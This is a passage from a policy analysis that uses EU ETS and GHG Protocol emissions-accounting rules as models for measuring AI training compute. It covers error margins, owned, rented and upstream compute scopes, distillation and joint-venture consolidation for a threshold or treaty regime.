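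Category B and C installations must normally meet the highest tier for their main fuels, while a category A site that burns gas needs only tier 2 for the quantity. The heating plant is in category B, so its gas measurement must be accurate to within 1.5 per cent, or about 840 tonnes of CO2. If the operator shows that this is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive, the plant may drop by up to two tiers, to 5 per cent or about 2,800 tonnes. Category C installations may drop by only one tier. For very small fuel streams, operators can use a conservative estimate.

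Operators that cannot meet even tier 1 for an important input may devise their own method if the uncertainty of the whole site's annual emissions stays within 7.5 per cent for category A, 5 per cent for B and 2.5 per cent for C. The limits are stricter for big sites because the same percentage error there amounts to more tonnes. An error of 7.5 per cent at a site that emits 50,000 tonnes is 3,750 tonnes, while an error of 2.5 per cent at a site that emits 5 million tonnes is 125,000 tonnes.

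### CO2 piped to another site

Some CO2 leaves an installation through a pipe instead of a chimney. Steelworks, for example, sell power stations waste gas that already contains CO2, for use as fuel. If the power station is in the ETS, it counts that CO2. Otherwise, the steelworks counts it.

Captured CO2 follows a similar rule. The sender may subtract it when it goes to a regulated capture site, pipeline or storage site, but a company that sells CO2 to a drinks manufacturer must count it as emitted. An exception covers CO2 that stays permanently bound in certain products. When the meter readings at the two ends of a pipe differ by no more than the meters' known uncertainty, both operators report the average. The European Commission uses the term "CO2 in transit" for gas that enters a pipeline network in one year and is still there at the end of that year.

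The closest equivalent in AI is a partly trained model that moves between data centres. The treatment described here is an inference from the ETS rules. Suppose developer D performs the first 6 × 10^25 operations in country A, then sends the model to a site in country B for the remaining 4 × 10^25. The site in country A can't subtract its operations when the model leaves, because it has already performed them. The model should arrive in country B with a record of its running total. Without one, the operator there would see only a run of 4 × 10^25 and couldn't know that the model was about to reach 10^26.

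### Small emitters and small data centres

Installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can use a simplified monitoring plan, monitor at tier 1 accuracy and rely on purchase records. Governments that apply equivalent measures may exclude many of these installations from the ETS.

Small data centres are harder to exempt. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres if a government is trying to evade an agreement. Four sites with 5,000 H100s each have the same combined rated speed as the site in country B, and exempting each of them would exempt the whole run.

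Road transport and buildings have far too many emitters to meter, so the EU requires fuel suppliers to report the fuel they release for consumption, at the point where excise duty normally falls due. Scher and Thiergart likewise favour tracking AI chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. But a litre of diesel produces a known amount of CO2 when burned, whereas the sale of a chip shows only how much computing its owner could do.

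### Two formulas for training compute

The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the training achieves. Suppose the site in country B has 20,000 H100s, each rated at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 40 per cent. It performs

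20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and needs about 5.06 million seconds, or 58.5 days, to reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

Utilisation is the weak point in the calculation. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, so over the same 58.5 days the site would perform between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 operations. The oxidation factor plays the same role in the boiler calculation, but it is usually so close to 1 that an error in it hardly matters.

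The architecture-based approach calculates training compute with the 6ND formula from the previous section (6 × parameters × training tokens). The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two come from the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and about four from the backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. These figures would be plausible for D's model.

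The formula needs correcting for some models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so the developer counts only the active parameters. Parameters that stay fixed during training need about four operations instead of six. The formula also leaves out some of the computation that grows with text length, though the omission often makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

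They recommend the hardware-based approach as the main method for regulators. It is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the design of their models. But it can't separate one use of a chip from another, so if a chip trains one model while running a second, the utilisation figure covers both. A developer also can't apply it to chips it has no access to, such as those developer E used to generate D's synthetic data.

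Keeping the logs is also harder than reading a gas meter. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip. They would ask developers for both estimates, which also serve as a check on each other, and use the harmonic mean, which favours the lower estimate. For example, estimates of 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 have a harmonic mean of 0.99 × 10^26, just below a limit of 10^26. An ETS regulator that wanted a conservative figure would choose 1.1 × 10^26.

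### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training has finished.

Developer D would probably report 1.1 × 10^26 operations, because the Commission's rules count the operations that generated its non-public synthetic data. The table shows the range in which the true figure could lie under this margin and under two of the ETS limits for a whole site.

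| Permitted error | True figure if D reports 1.1 × 10^26 | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (AI guidelines) | 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^26 | Unknown |
| 7.5% (ETS category A) | 1.02 to 1.18 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2.5% (ETS category C) | 1.07 to 1.13 × 10^26 | Yes |

With a 30 per cent margin, the true value behind any report between about 0.77 × 10^26 and 1.43 × 10^26 could be above or below 10^26. The comparison slightly favours the AI guidelines, because the ETS figures are 95 per cent ranges and the Commission gives no confidence level for its 30 per cent.

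A margin this wide is tolerable for the AI Act's presumption, which a developer can contest, but not for a ban. Larger errors would be tolerable in the ETS than under a ban, because errors at different installations partly cancel out, while a single training run has no other runs to offset its error. If 100 equal installations each have an independent error of 7.5 per cent, the error in their total is about 0.75 per cent.

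One solution is to apply the limit to the top of the error range, though this is an inference, not a published proposal. A developer with a 30 per cent margin would have to stop when its own estimate reached 7.7 × 10^25, while one that could prove a margin of 5 per cent could continue to 9.5 × 10^25. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better records. The Llama comparison suggests that, for an ordinary model, a figure calculated from the actual token count could be accurate to well within 30 per cent.

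### The covered chip cluster as an installation

A compute regime also needs to define what counts as a site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers one possible definition, the "covered chip cluster", which is any connected set of AI chips above the 16-H100 limit described earlier. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would qualify. The site in country B is 1,250 times the limit.

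Like the ETS's 20-megawatt threshold, this one depends on the equipment's capacity rather than its past use, so an inspector can apply it before anyone switches the machines on. At full rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, and about two years to perform 10^24, the level at which it imposes a ban.

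Governments would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction. The draft also bars owners from splitting a cluster or rotating chips between sites to stay below the limit, which closes the kind of gap the ETS leaves for boilers under 3 megawatts.

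The boundary is less clear than in the ETS. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if their owners network them to work on a task together. If D trained its model at both sites simultaneously, the sites in countries A and B would arguably form one cluster. The draft makes each government responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction but doesn't explain how to register one that spans two. A practical answer, again an inference, would be to register chips by building and add up operations by training run.

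Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to show what chips did, which a register of chips doesn't record. A data centre logs its chips' activities, lets inspectors verify the log, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This works much like the steelworks' mass balance, with chip-hours in place of carbon.

The unexplained remainder would have to be very small. The site in country B has about 175 million chip-hours a year. If its operator can't account for 5 per cent of them, the missing hours are enough for 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. That is above the EU's threshold and 12 times the level at which the draft treaty's ban applies.

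### Why the count must start before the run

If D's 58.5 days of training in country B began on 4 January 2027, they would end in early March. On the ETS timetable, the report would be due on 31 March 2028 and the allowances on 30 September 2028, almost 19 months after the model was finished. An operator that has emitted too much can still buy allowances then, but a developer can't make up for training a forbidden model that way. A regulator could order the developer to delete the model, but others may have copies by then.

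The site in B would reach the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours and the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than 15 days. Even a monthly report would come too late, so the ETS steps worth copying are the first two, the permit and the approved monitoring plan.

The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer could be said to know:

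| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum available compute, approximate model size |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
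| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of use |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final total |

They choose the fourth. By then the developer can make a confident estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. Earlier notice would give regulators more time but less reliable estimates. The timing is less certain than the table suggests, since their executive summary puts the first notification three to four weeks before training. They would require fuller information once training ends and again when the model is final.

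The European Commission also expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, but the two-week period can delay the notice. If D commits its chips ten days before the start and then uses the full two weeks, the Commission learns of the run four days after it starts. Developers don't need permission to begin, so the late notice doesn't break the law, but it makes an evaluation harder to plan.

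Under a ban, developers would have to get approval for a run as well as give notice of it. Scher and colleagues would require a report before any run above 10^22 operations, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to give written approval, and the treaty's technical body could later order a pause. A few days would be a short time for that review. A regulator modelled on the ETS could approve the measurement method during the scaling experiments, then authorise a fixed number of operations when the developer commits its chips. The operator would report its running total each day. The site in B performs 6.8 × 10^23 operations a day, less than 1 per cent of a 10^26 limit, so the regulator would know well in advance that a run was approaching the limit.

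This arrangement assumes that a run has a clear beginning. Erben and colleagues note that developers may move to continuous training and keep updating a model without a single moment of commitment. They suggest that the duty to notify should then arise when a developer commits to a programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

A model's compute count also has no fixed end date. An ETS operator restarts its count each January, but the European Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model and expects the company to keep monitoring the total. D's model is at exactly 10^26 operations even without the synthetic data, so any further training would put it over a limit set at that figure.

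## Scopes 1, 2 and 3 as categories for owned, rented and upstream compute

An ETS operator reports only the emissions of its own site. Developer D can't account for its model's compute by reporting only its own operations, because C ran the chips for 4 × 10^25 of the operations and E performed another 10^25 to produce the synthetic data. Companies that report emissions have the same difficulty with their landlords and suppliers, and they usually handle it with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's three scopes.

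### One tonne in three reports

The GHG Protocol's Scope 3 standard separates Scope 1, a company's direct emissions, from Scopes 2 and 3 by who owns or controls the source. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling the company buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain.

Suppose a power plant emits half a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and sells 2,000 megawatt-hours to a factory that makes bicycle frames. The plant reports 1,000 tonnes in Scope 1, and the factory reports the same 1,000 tonnes in Scope 2. A bicycle maker that buys a quarter of the frames reports 250 tonnes in Scope 3. The three reports add up to 2,250 tonnes, though the plant emitted only 1,000.

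The overlap is deliberate, because each of the three can help reduce the tonnes it reports. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* warns against adding Scope 3 figures across companies to get a region's total. If a reduction earns money or credits, the companies should agree by contract which of them owns it.

The standard defines Scopes 1 and 2 so that no two companies report the same emission in the same scope. So, in principle, adding up only the Scope 1 figures counts each company's emissions once.

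Scope 3 has 15 categories:

| Upstream (things the company buys) | Downstream (things it sells or finances) |
|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | 9. Transport and distribution |
| 2. Capital goods | 10. Processing of sold products |
| 3. Fuel and energy activities outside Scopes 1 and 2 | 11. Use of sold products |
| 4. Transport and distribution | 12. End-of-life treatment of sold products |
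| 5. Waste | 13. Leased assets (as landlord) |
| 6. Business travel | 14. Franchises |
| 7. Employee commuting | 15. Investments |
| 8. Leased assets (as tenant) | |

Some categories include emissions from other years. A manufacturer that sells a heater in 2026 reports the emissions from the heater's whole expected life in its 2026 inventory. In the year a company buys a machine, it likewise counts all the emissions from making it. A compute ledger could assign the compute used to produce bought data to the training run that used the data, regardless of when the supplier produced it.

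### Leased assets

Rented equipment can fall into any of the three scopes. The result depends on the type of lease and on the company's consolidation approach, the rule that decides which operations it counts as its own. Deloitte's *7.3 Lessee Accounting for Emissions From Leased Assets*, a guide for accountants, separates finance leases from operating leases. A finance lease gives the tenant the risks and rewards of ownership, so the tenant reports the asset's emissions in Scopes 1 and 2. An operating lease leaves ownership with the landlord, and the two companies' reports then depend on the approach each has chosen. For a building that the tenant runs, the results are:

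| Approach | Tenant reports in | Landlord reports in |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or financial control | Scope 3, category 8 | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| Operational control | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3, category 13 |

If both companies use the same approach, exactly one of them reports the building in Scopes 1 and 2, but each company chooses its own approach. If the tenant counts what it owns and the landlord counts what it operates, both will put the building in Scope 3, and neither will report its boiler in Scope 1. With the choices reversed, both will report the boiler in Scope 1. Under a cap, the first mismatch would leave the boiler's emissions out, and the second would count them against the cap twice.

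A tenant that leases an asset for part of the year counts only the emissions from that part, according to the GHG Protocol (2022). The rule would suit a developer that rents chips for 58.5 days.

### Two figures for the same electricity

Electricity from every plant on a grid mixes, so nobody can trace a customer's supply to one plant. The Protocol's 2015 guidance therefore requires companies with electricity contracts to report Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based figure multiplies consumption by the average emission rate of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the emission rates of the electricity the company has paid for, which it can document with certificates from a wind or solar farm. For any remaining consumption, the company should use the residual mix, which is the average emission rate of electricity that no one has claimed.

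A warehouse that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours on a grid averaging 0.4 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour has a location-based figure of 400 tonnes. If it buys wind certificates for 900 megawatt-hours and the residual mix averages 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its market-based figure is 50 tonnes (the remaining 100 megawatt-hours × 0.5).

The gap can be far wider than that. These are Scope 2 emissions from Meta's *2023 Environmental Data Index* (2023):

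| Meta, 2022 | Location-based (t CO2e) | Market-based (t CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 3,921,611 | 273 |
| Altoona, Iowa | 474,826 | 0 |
| Leased data centres | 323,060 | 0 |
| Odense, Denmark | 49,198 | 273 |

Meta's electricity use rose by 22 per cent between 2021 and 2022, while its market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 89 per cent. The rules allow both market-based and location-based figures, but only the location-based figure shows that Meta's data centres were drawing more power from grids that burn fossil fuel. The gap between the two persisted in 2024, for which Meta (2025) reported location-based emissions of 5,967,348 tonnes and market-based emissions of 1,358.

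A single leased building's emissions can fall under two scopes. Meta counts the leased sites in Scope 2 but puts the emissions from their overhead electricity in Scope 3, category 8. It previously put those overhead emissions in category 3.

### The dispute over hourly matching

Most companies match their certificates to their consumption over a whole year. Suppose a data centre draws a constant 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, and buys the output of a solar farm that generates 30 megawatts for eight hours a day. The totals match, so the data centre can claim to run entirely on solar power. Matched hour by hour, the solar farm covers only 80 of the 240 megawatt-hours, because the data centre can't use the daytime surplus and has no solar power for the other 16 hours.

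The Protocol's staff and experts proposed closing this gap. Under the proposal, described in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), large companies would have to match certificates to their consumption by the hour, using electricity from places that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies could continue with annual matching. Companies without hourly data could use standard load profiles, and a clause would protect existing contracts.

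Nearly 1,100 responses arrived from 56 countries. According to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, 22 per cent of all respondents and 12 per cent of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and be expensive to administer and audit. Supporters replied that annual matching lets companies claim clean power without paying for enough of it when the grid is dirty.

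pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) presents Google as a leading advocate of stricter matching, while an adviser at Schneider Electric argues in it that most markets can't yet track hourly data and most companies lack the staff to handle it. Later progress supports his point about tracking. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* reports that, of five large registry operators with grants to prepare for hourly certificates, one had met its technical milestones by November 2026 and the other four expected to finish in early 2027.

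The low support is limited evidence about whether hourly matching is accurate, because companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 per cent of respondents, and many of them would bear the cost or advise those who would. Non-profit groups and academics were split.

In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of settling on one. The GHG Protocol (2026) also announced that it would merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the equivalent standard from the International Organization for Standardization, and consult on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027. Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* (2026) gives an estimated final publication date of the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, companies use the 2015 guidance.

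Hourly data may become public sooner through new rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets. The rules will require major electricity users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation by the hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Trellis reports that the initiative has left hourly matching itself optional for now.

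### Three categories of compute

No source discussed here sorts compute into scopes, so the mapping below is an inference.

| Category | Emissions | Compute | D's model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Sources the company owns or controls | Operations on the developer's own chips | 6 × 10^25 |
| Scope 2 | Energy it buys | Operations on chips it rents | 4 × 10^25 |
| Scope 3 | The rest of its value chain | Operations behind data, model outputs and services it buys | 1 × 10^25 |

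Rented chips resemble purchased electricity because the supplier runs the equipment and the customer uses what it produces. Giving them their own category also means that D and C don't have to agree on whether their contract is an operating lease. Either way, D reports the operations as rented and C reports them as performed on its own chips. D's 40 per cent stake in the site is a separate problem and doesn't affect this example, in which C counts the whole site.

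The upstream category is more varied. It includes synthetic data like E's, answers that a developer obtains by querying another company's model, and contractors' work. A contractor who writes example answers by hand uses almost no compute, but one who has a model write them may use a great deal without telling the developer.

The companies' reports would look like this, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Company | Own chips | Rented chips | Upstream | Total |
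|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 11 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The companies' totals add up to 1.6 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 1.1 × 10^26. This overlap isn't a problem if the categories are kept separate. A regulator can add up D's row to find how much compute went into the model, or add up the column for the companies' own chips to find how much all three performed. Both sums are 1.1 × 10^26 here because the three companies worked on only one model. If C had also trained a model for somebody else, the column's sum would be larger and D's row would stay the same.

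The Scope 2 dispute suggests two rules for the rented category. Developers should not be able to subtract operations by buying certificates, for the same reason that they should not be able to trade allowances. The ledger should also record the operations the chips performed rather than the capacity the customer paid for. D's contract gives it 20,000 H100s for 58.5 days, enough for 10^26 operations at full rated speed. The chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation, so the logs record 4 × 10^25. Using the contract figure would inflate D's total by more than half.

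### Which upstream compute counts

The emissions categories don't settle how far upstream a developer must go. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for rules that set thresholds on a model's compute or cost:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the project spends upstream of the final system.
2. Leave out the compute and costs behind open resources that already existed.
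3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where precise figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

They knew of only two earlier sets of public guidelines, the European Commission's, which was then still a draft, and a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. By their account, the Forum's brief, like their own proposal, leaves out open resources and accepts reasonable estimates, but it doesn't count the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a developer uses to train another. They object that such exclusions let developers hide much of their work.

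Casper and colleagues describe the Forum as representing industry interests. But the Future of Life Institute, which favours strict regulation of AI, employs one of them and funds the other two. Their paper sets out principles and leaves the detailed standards to later work, so nobody has yet shown that companies applying the principles would arrive at the same number.

The final version of the European Commission's guidelines is more specific. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The table compares this version with the seven principles, which are taken literally where they don't name an item.

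| Item | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Counts | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Counts, unless the teacher is an open resource |
| Training a model whose weights the developer reuses | Counts | Counts, unless the weights are an open resource |
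| Training a separate reward model, which scores answers | Excluded | Counts |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Counts, as it updates the model's parameters | Excluded if it only reduces risk |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Counts |

Both would include E's data in D's total. The Commission's rule also covers samples that E generated and threw away. If E produced 100 answers and kept the best ten, all 100 count, because E needed them to find those ten.

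If E had publicly released its data before D used them, the Commission would exclude the 10^25 operations used to generate them, and D's total would fall from 1.1 × 10^26 to exactly 10^26. The Commission's reason is that it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data. Casper and colleagues point out that developers could exploit such an exemption by releasing half-finished components of their own models. They suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released within, for example, six months before the project began. Their definition of a developer includes formal partnerships, so D couldn't avoid the rule by having a formal partner make the release.

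The exemption for safety work would give developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as risk reduction. Casper and colleagues would therefore require a justification that an auditor could test, though they concede that the two are hard to separate.

### The distillation gap

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developers produced it partly by distilling a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and the budget leaves out the compute used to train R1.

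Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models. The final guidelines let developers leave out the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation, so that part of their paper's comparison no longer holds.

To see the size of the gap, suppose D uses its 500-billion-parameter model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, to write 2 trillion tokens of text. D then trains a 50-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion.

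| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the teacher's text | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 2 × 10^24 |
| Total under the Commission's guidelines | | 5 × 10^24 |
| Total with the teacher's training | | about 1.05 × 10^26 |

The Commission's total is half the EU threshold of 10^25. Including the teacher's training raises it to more than ten times the threshold. The rule on discarded samples narrows the difference between the two totals, because a developer that discards more samples has to count more text. If D kept only one answer in ten, the teacher would have to generate 20 trillion tokens, and the Commission's total would rise to 2.3 × 10^25.

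There is a reasonable case for the Commission's choice. A teacher model may have hundreds of students, many of them small models for narrow tasks, and adding 10^26 operations to each would put them all over the threshold whether or not they were dangerous. The threshold would then no longer distinguish the most advanced models. A developer that buys a few answers from another company's model may also not know how much compute went into that model.

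In emissions accounting, a company that buys a lorry counts the emissions from building it, while a company that hires a haulier must count the emissions from the fuel but may leave out those from building the lorry. The Commission likewise counts all the compute used to train a model when a developer reuses its weights, but only the compute used to generate its outputs when a developer uses those instead. The analogy is limited because hiring a lorry doesn't give the customer any part of it, while training on a teacher model's outputs can give the student some of the teacher's abilities.

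Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would not solve the problem either. With 100 students, the division would add only 10^24 operations to each student's total, though each could have learned from the whole teacher. For a ban on dangerous capabilities, it is safer to count the teacher's full compute toward any student trained substantially on its outputs, unless tests show that the student has acquired little of the teacher's ability. For a disclosure law, the ledger could list the teacher's compute on a separate line and leave it out of the total compared with the threshold.

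### Guesses and itemised estimates

One objection to counting upstream compute is that developers would have to invent the figures. D knows how many tokens it bought from E, but may not know the size of E's model or how much text E discarded. Suppose D received 2 trillion tokens. If E's model has between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and E kept between a fifth and all of its output, the upstream compute lies between 4 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 50-fold range.

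For years, changes in method have been hard to separate from changes in emissions in corporate climate reports. Scope 3 made up 99 per cent of Meta's market-based total in 2022, and Meta has changed its methods for several categories. Its reported emissions from customers' use of its products fell from 390,000 tonnes in 2020 to 106,232 in 2021, the first year to which it applied better data. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how much of that fall was real.

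Casper and colleagues reply that reasonable estimates are enough if the developer documents each one in an itemised report. For every activity, the developer would describe the work, explain any exemption or estimate, and show the calculation. If a supplier keeps its compute secret, the developer could estimate it from the market price of computing.

Prices can help developers estimate a supplier's compute, but the estimates will be too low if several developers buy the same data. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A supplier that charged D $14 million to generate data for D alone probably used no more than 10^25 operations. But E could sell the same data to five developers for $2.8 million each, and each would estimate only 2 × 10^24 operations. The separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues propose as a backup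 would also miss most of the work, since each developer paid only a fifth of the cost.

The precision required of the ledger depends on the size of the upstream share. Doubling the estimate for E's data would raise D's total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26. That is a 9 per cent increase, well within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, so itemised estimates are good enough there. A ban at 10^26 would require more precise figures if a developer had already used 9 × 10^25 on its own and rented chips, because the same purchase of 2 trillion tokens could bring its total to anywhere from 9.04 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26.

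E has a record of the operations in its own logs, so it doesn't have to guess. A compute regime could require suppliers to declare the compute behind the data they sell. Suppliers that want to hide the size of their models could send the figure directly to the regulator. This goes further than Casper and colleagues, who put the duty to report on the developer. Suppliers outside the regime could refuse, so a cap would need a deliberately high default for undeclared data, just as the ETS substitutes a high reading when an instrument breaks. Developers close to the limit would then prefer suppliers that keep logs.

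## Equity share or control: dividing jointly owned compute

C owns 60 per cent of the site in country B and runs it, and D owns the other 40 per cent. The previous section assigned all of the site's operations to C, but this is only one of the ways the GHG Protocol lets companies divide a joint venture's emissions.

### Three tests of what belongs to a company

The rules are in the Protocol's Corporate Standard of 2004, which the WBCSD, a business association, published with the World Resources Institute. A company chooses one of three consolidation approaches and applies it at every level of the group:

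- **Equity share.** The company counts a percentage of each operation's emissions equal to its economic interest, meaning its share of the risks and rewards. This is normally the percentage it owns. If the two differ, the economic interest decides.
- **Financial control.** The company counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies in order to benefit economically. In practice, it checks whether it fully consolidates the operation in its financial accounts. It can have financial control with less than half the shares.
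- **Operational control.** The company counts all the emissions if it or a subsidiary has full authority to introduce and implement operating policies. This is usually whoever holds the operating licence, even if large investments need the other owners' consent.

Under either control approach, a company normally leaves out operations that it partly owns but doesn't control. The one exception, according to Deloitte's *Control Approach*, is that partners with joint financial control each count their equity share under the financial control approach. Other stakes without control go into Scope 3 as investments, according to the GHG Protocol.

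Suppose an oil field emits 1 million tonnes of CO2e a year. Company P owns 55 per cent and consolidates the field in its accounts, Q owns 30 per cent and operates it, and R owns 15 per cent.

| Company | Equity share (t) | Financial control (t) | Operational control (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 550,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Q | 300,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| R | 150,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to the field's emissions because all three companies use the same approach. If they used different approaches, they could count the field's emissions twice or not at all, as with the leased building in the previous section.

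### How much the choice matters

The Corporate Standard has a longer example, a chemicals group called Holland Industries with interests in eight operations. It gives only percentages, but if each operation emitted 100,000 tonnes, the group would report about 419,000 tonnes under equity share, 483,000 under financial control and 500,000 under operational control.

The differences are much larger for single operations. Holland owns 43 per cent of QuickFix but counts all of its emissions under both control approaches, because Holland runs QuickFix and treats it as a subsidiary. It owns 56 per cent of Nallo but counts none of its emissions under either control approach, because Nallo sets its own operating policies and Holland's accounts don't consolidate it. If nobody else controls Nallo, no owner using a control approach reports its emissions in Scope 1.

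Kasperzak, Kureljusic and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Carbon Emissions*, conclude that the choice of approach significantly affects the emissions firms report. The size of the effect depends on the company's structure. A company that wholly owns and runs all its sites gets the same total under all three approaches, but an oil company with dozens of joint ventures may get different totals.

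Most companies choose operational control. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard, Discussion Paper* (2025), a working draft, gives these shares for companies that reported publicly in 2023 through CDP, a disclosure platform:

| Approach | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Operational control | 68% |
| Financial control | 23% |
| Equity share | 2% |
| Other | 4% |
| Left blank | 3% |

The shares had barely changed since 2018. ISS ESG's *Boundaries Matter* found that 13 of the 15 largest emitters in oil and gas, where joint ownership is common, used operational control, and one company used each of the other two approaches.

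Convenience explains part of this, because an operator has its own meter readings, while a minority owner has to ask for them or estimate. In the 2004 standard's case study, Shell chose operational control partly because it could then vouch for the quality of the data. BP, the standard's example of equity share, included fields that other companies ran. BP has since switched its headline figure to operational control, and bp (2026) reports 34.3 million tonnes of CO2e for 2025 on that basis. That figure isn't directly comparable with BP's old equity-share totals, because they cover different sets of sites.

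### The proposed revision

The Protocol's working group wants to drop equity share. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress update, few companies use it and removing it would make reports easier to compare. The group would recommend financial control, defined so that a company that consolidates a business in its financial statements also consolidates that business's emissions.

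This would change how companies report joint ventures. Leading accounting standards no longer let each partner in a joint venture consolidate its share. Under the draft, a partner without financial control would leave the venture out of Scopes 1 and 2 and report its share in Scope 3. If no partner has financial control, nobody reports the venture's emissions in Scope 1.

As a partial remedy, the group proposes that when financial control gives an incomplete picture, companies should also report emissions they control operationally but not financially, as a separate figure outside the inventory total. At a meeting in July 2026, 29 of 41 members supported a version of this, including seven who wanted minor edits, and seven opposed it, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026). The poll was indicative, so the text could still change.

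The GHG Protocol draft would keep operational control as an alternative but change its definition. Instead of "full authority", the test would be the power or practical ability to direct an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect emissions. If several parties were involved, the one with the greatest power or ability would have control. This test would be harder to avoid by rewriting a contract, but it would require more judgement.

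### Who counts the joint site?

None of these sources applies the three approaches to compute, so the following calculations are inferences. They count only operations on chips a company owns or controls, in units of 10^25 FLOP. D's first site performed 6 units, the joint site performed 4, and E used 1 to generate the data.

| Approach | D | C | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 11 |
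| Operational control | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
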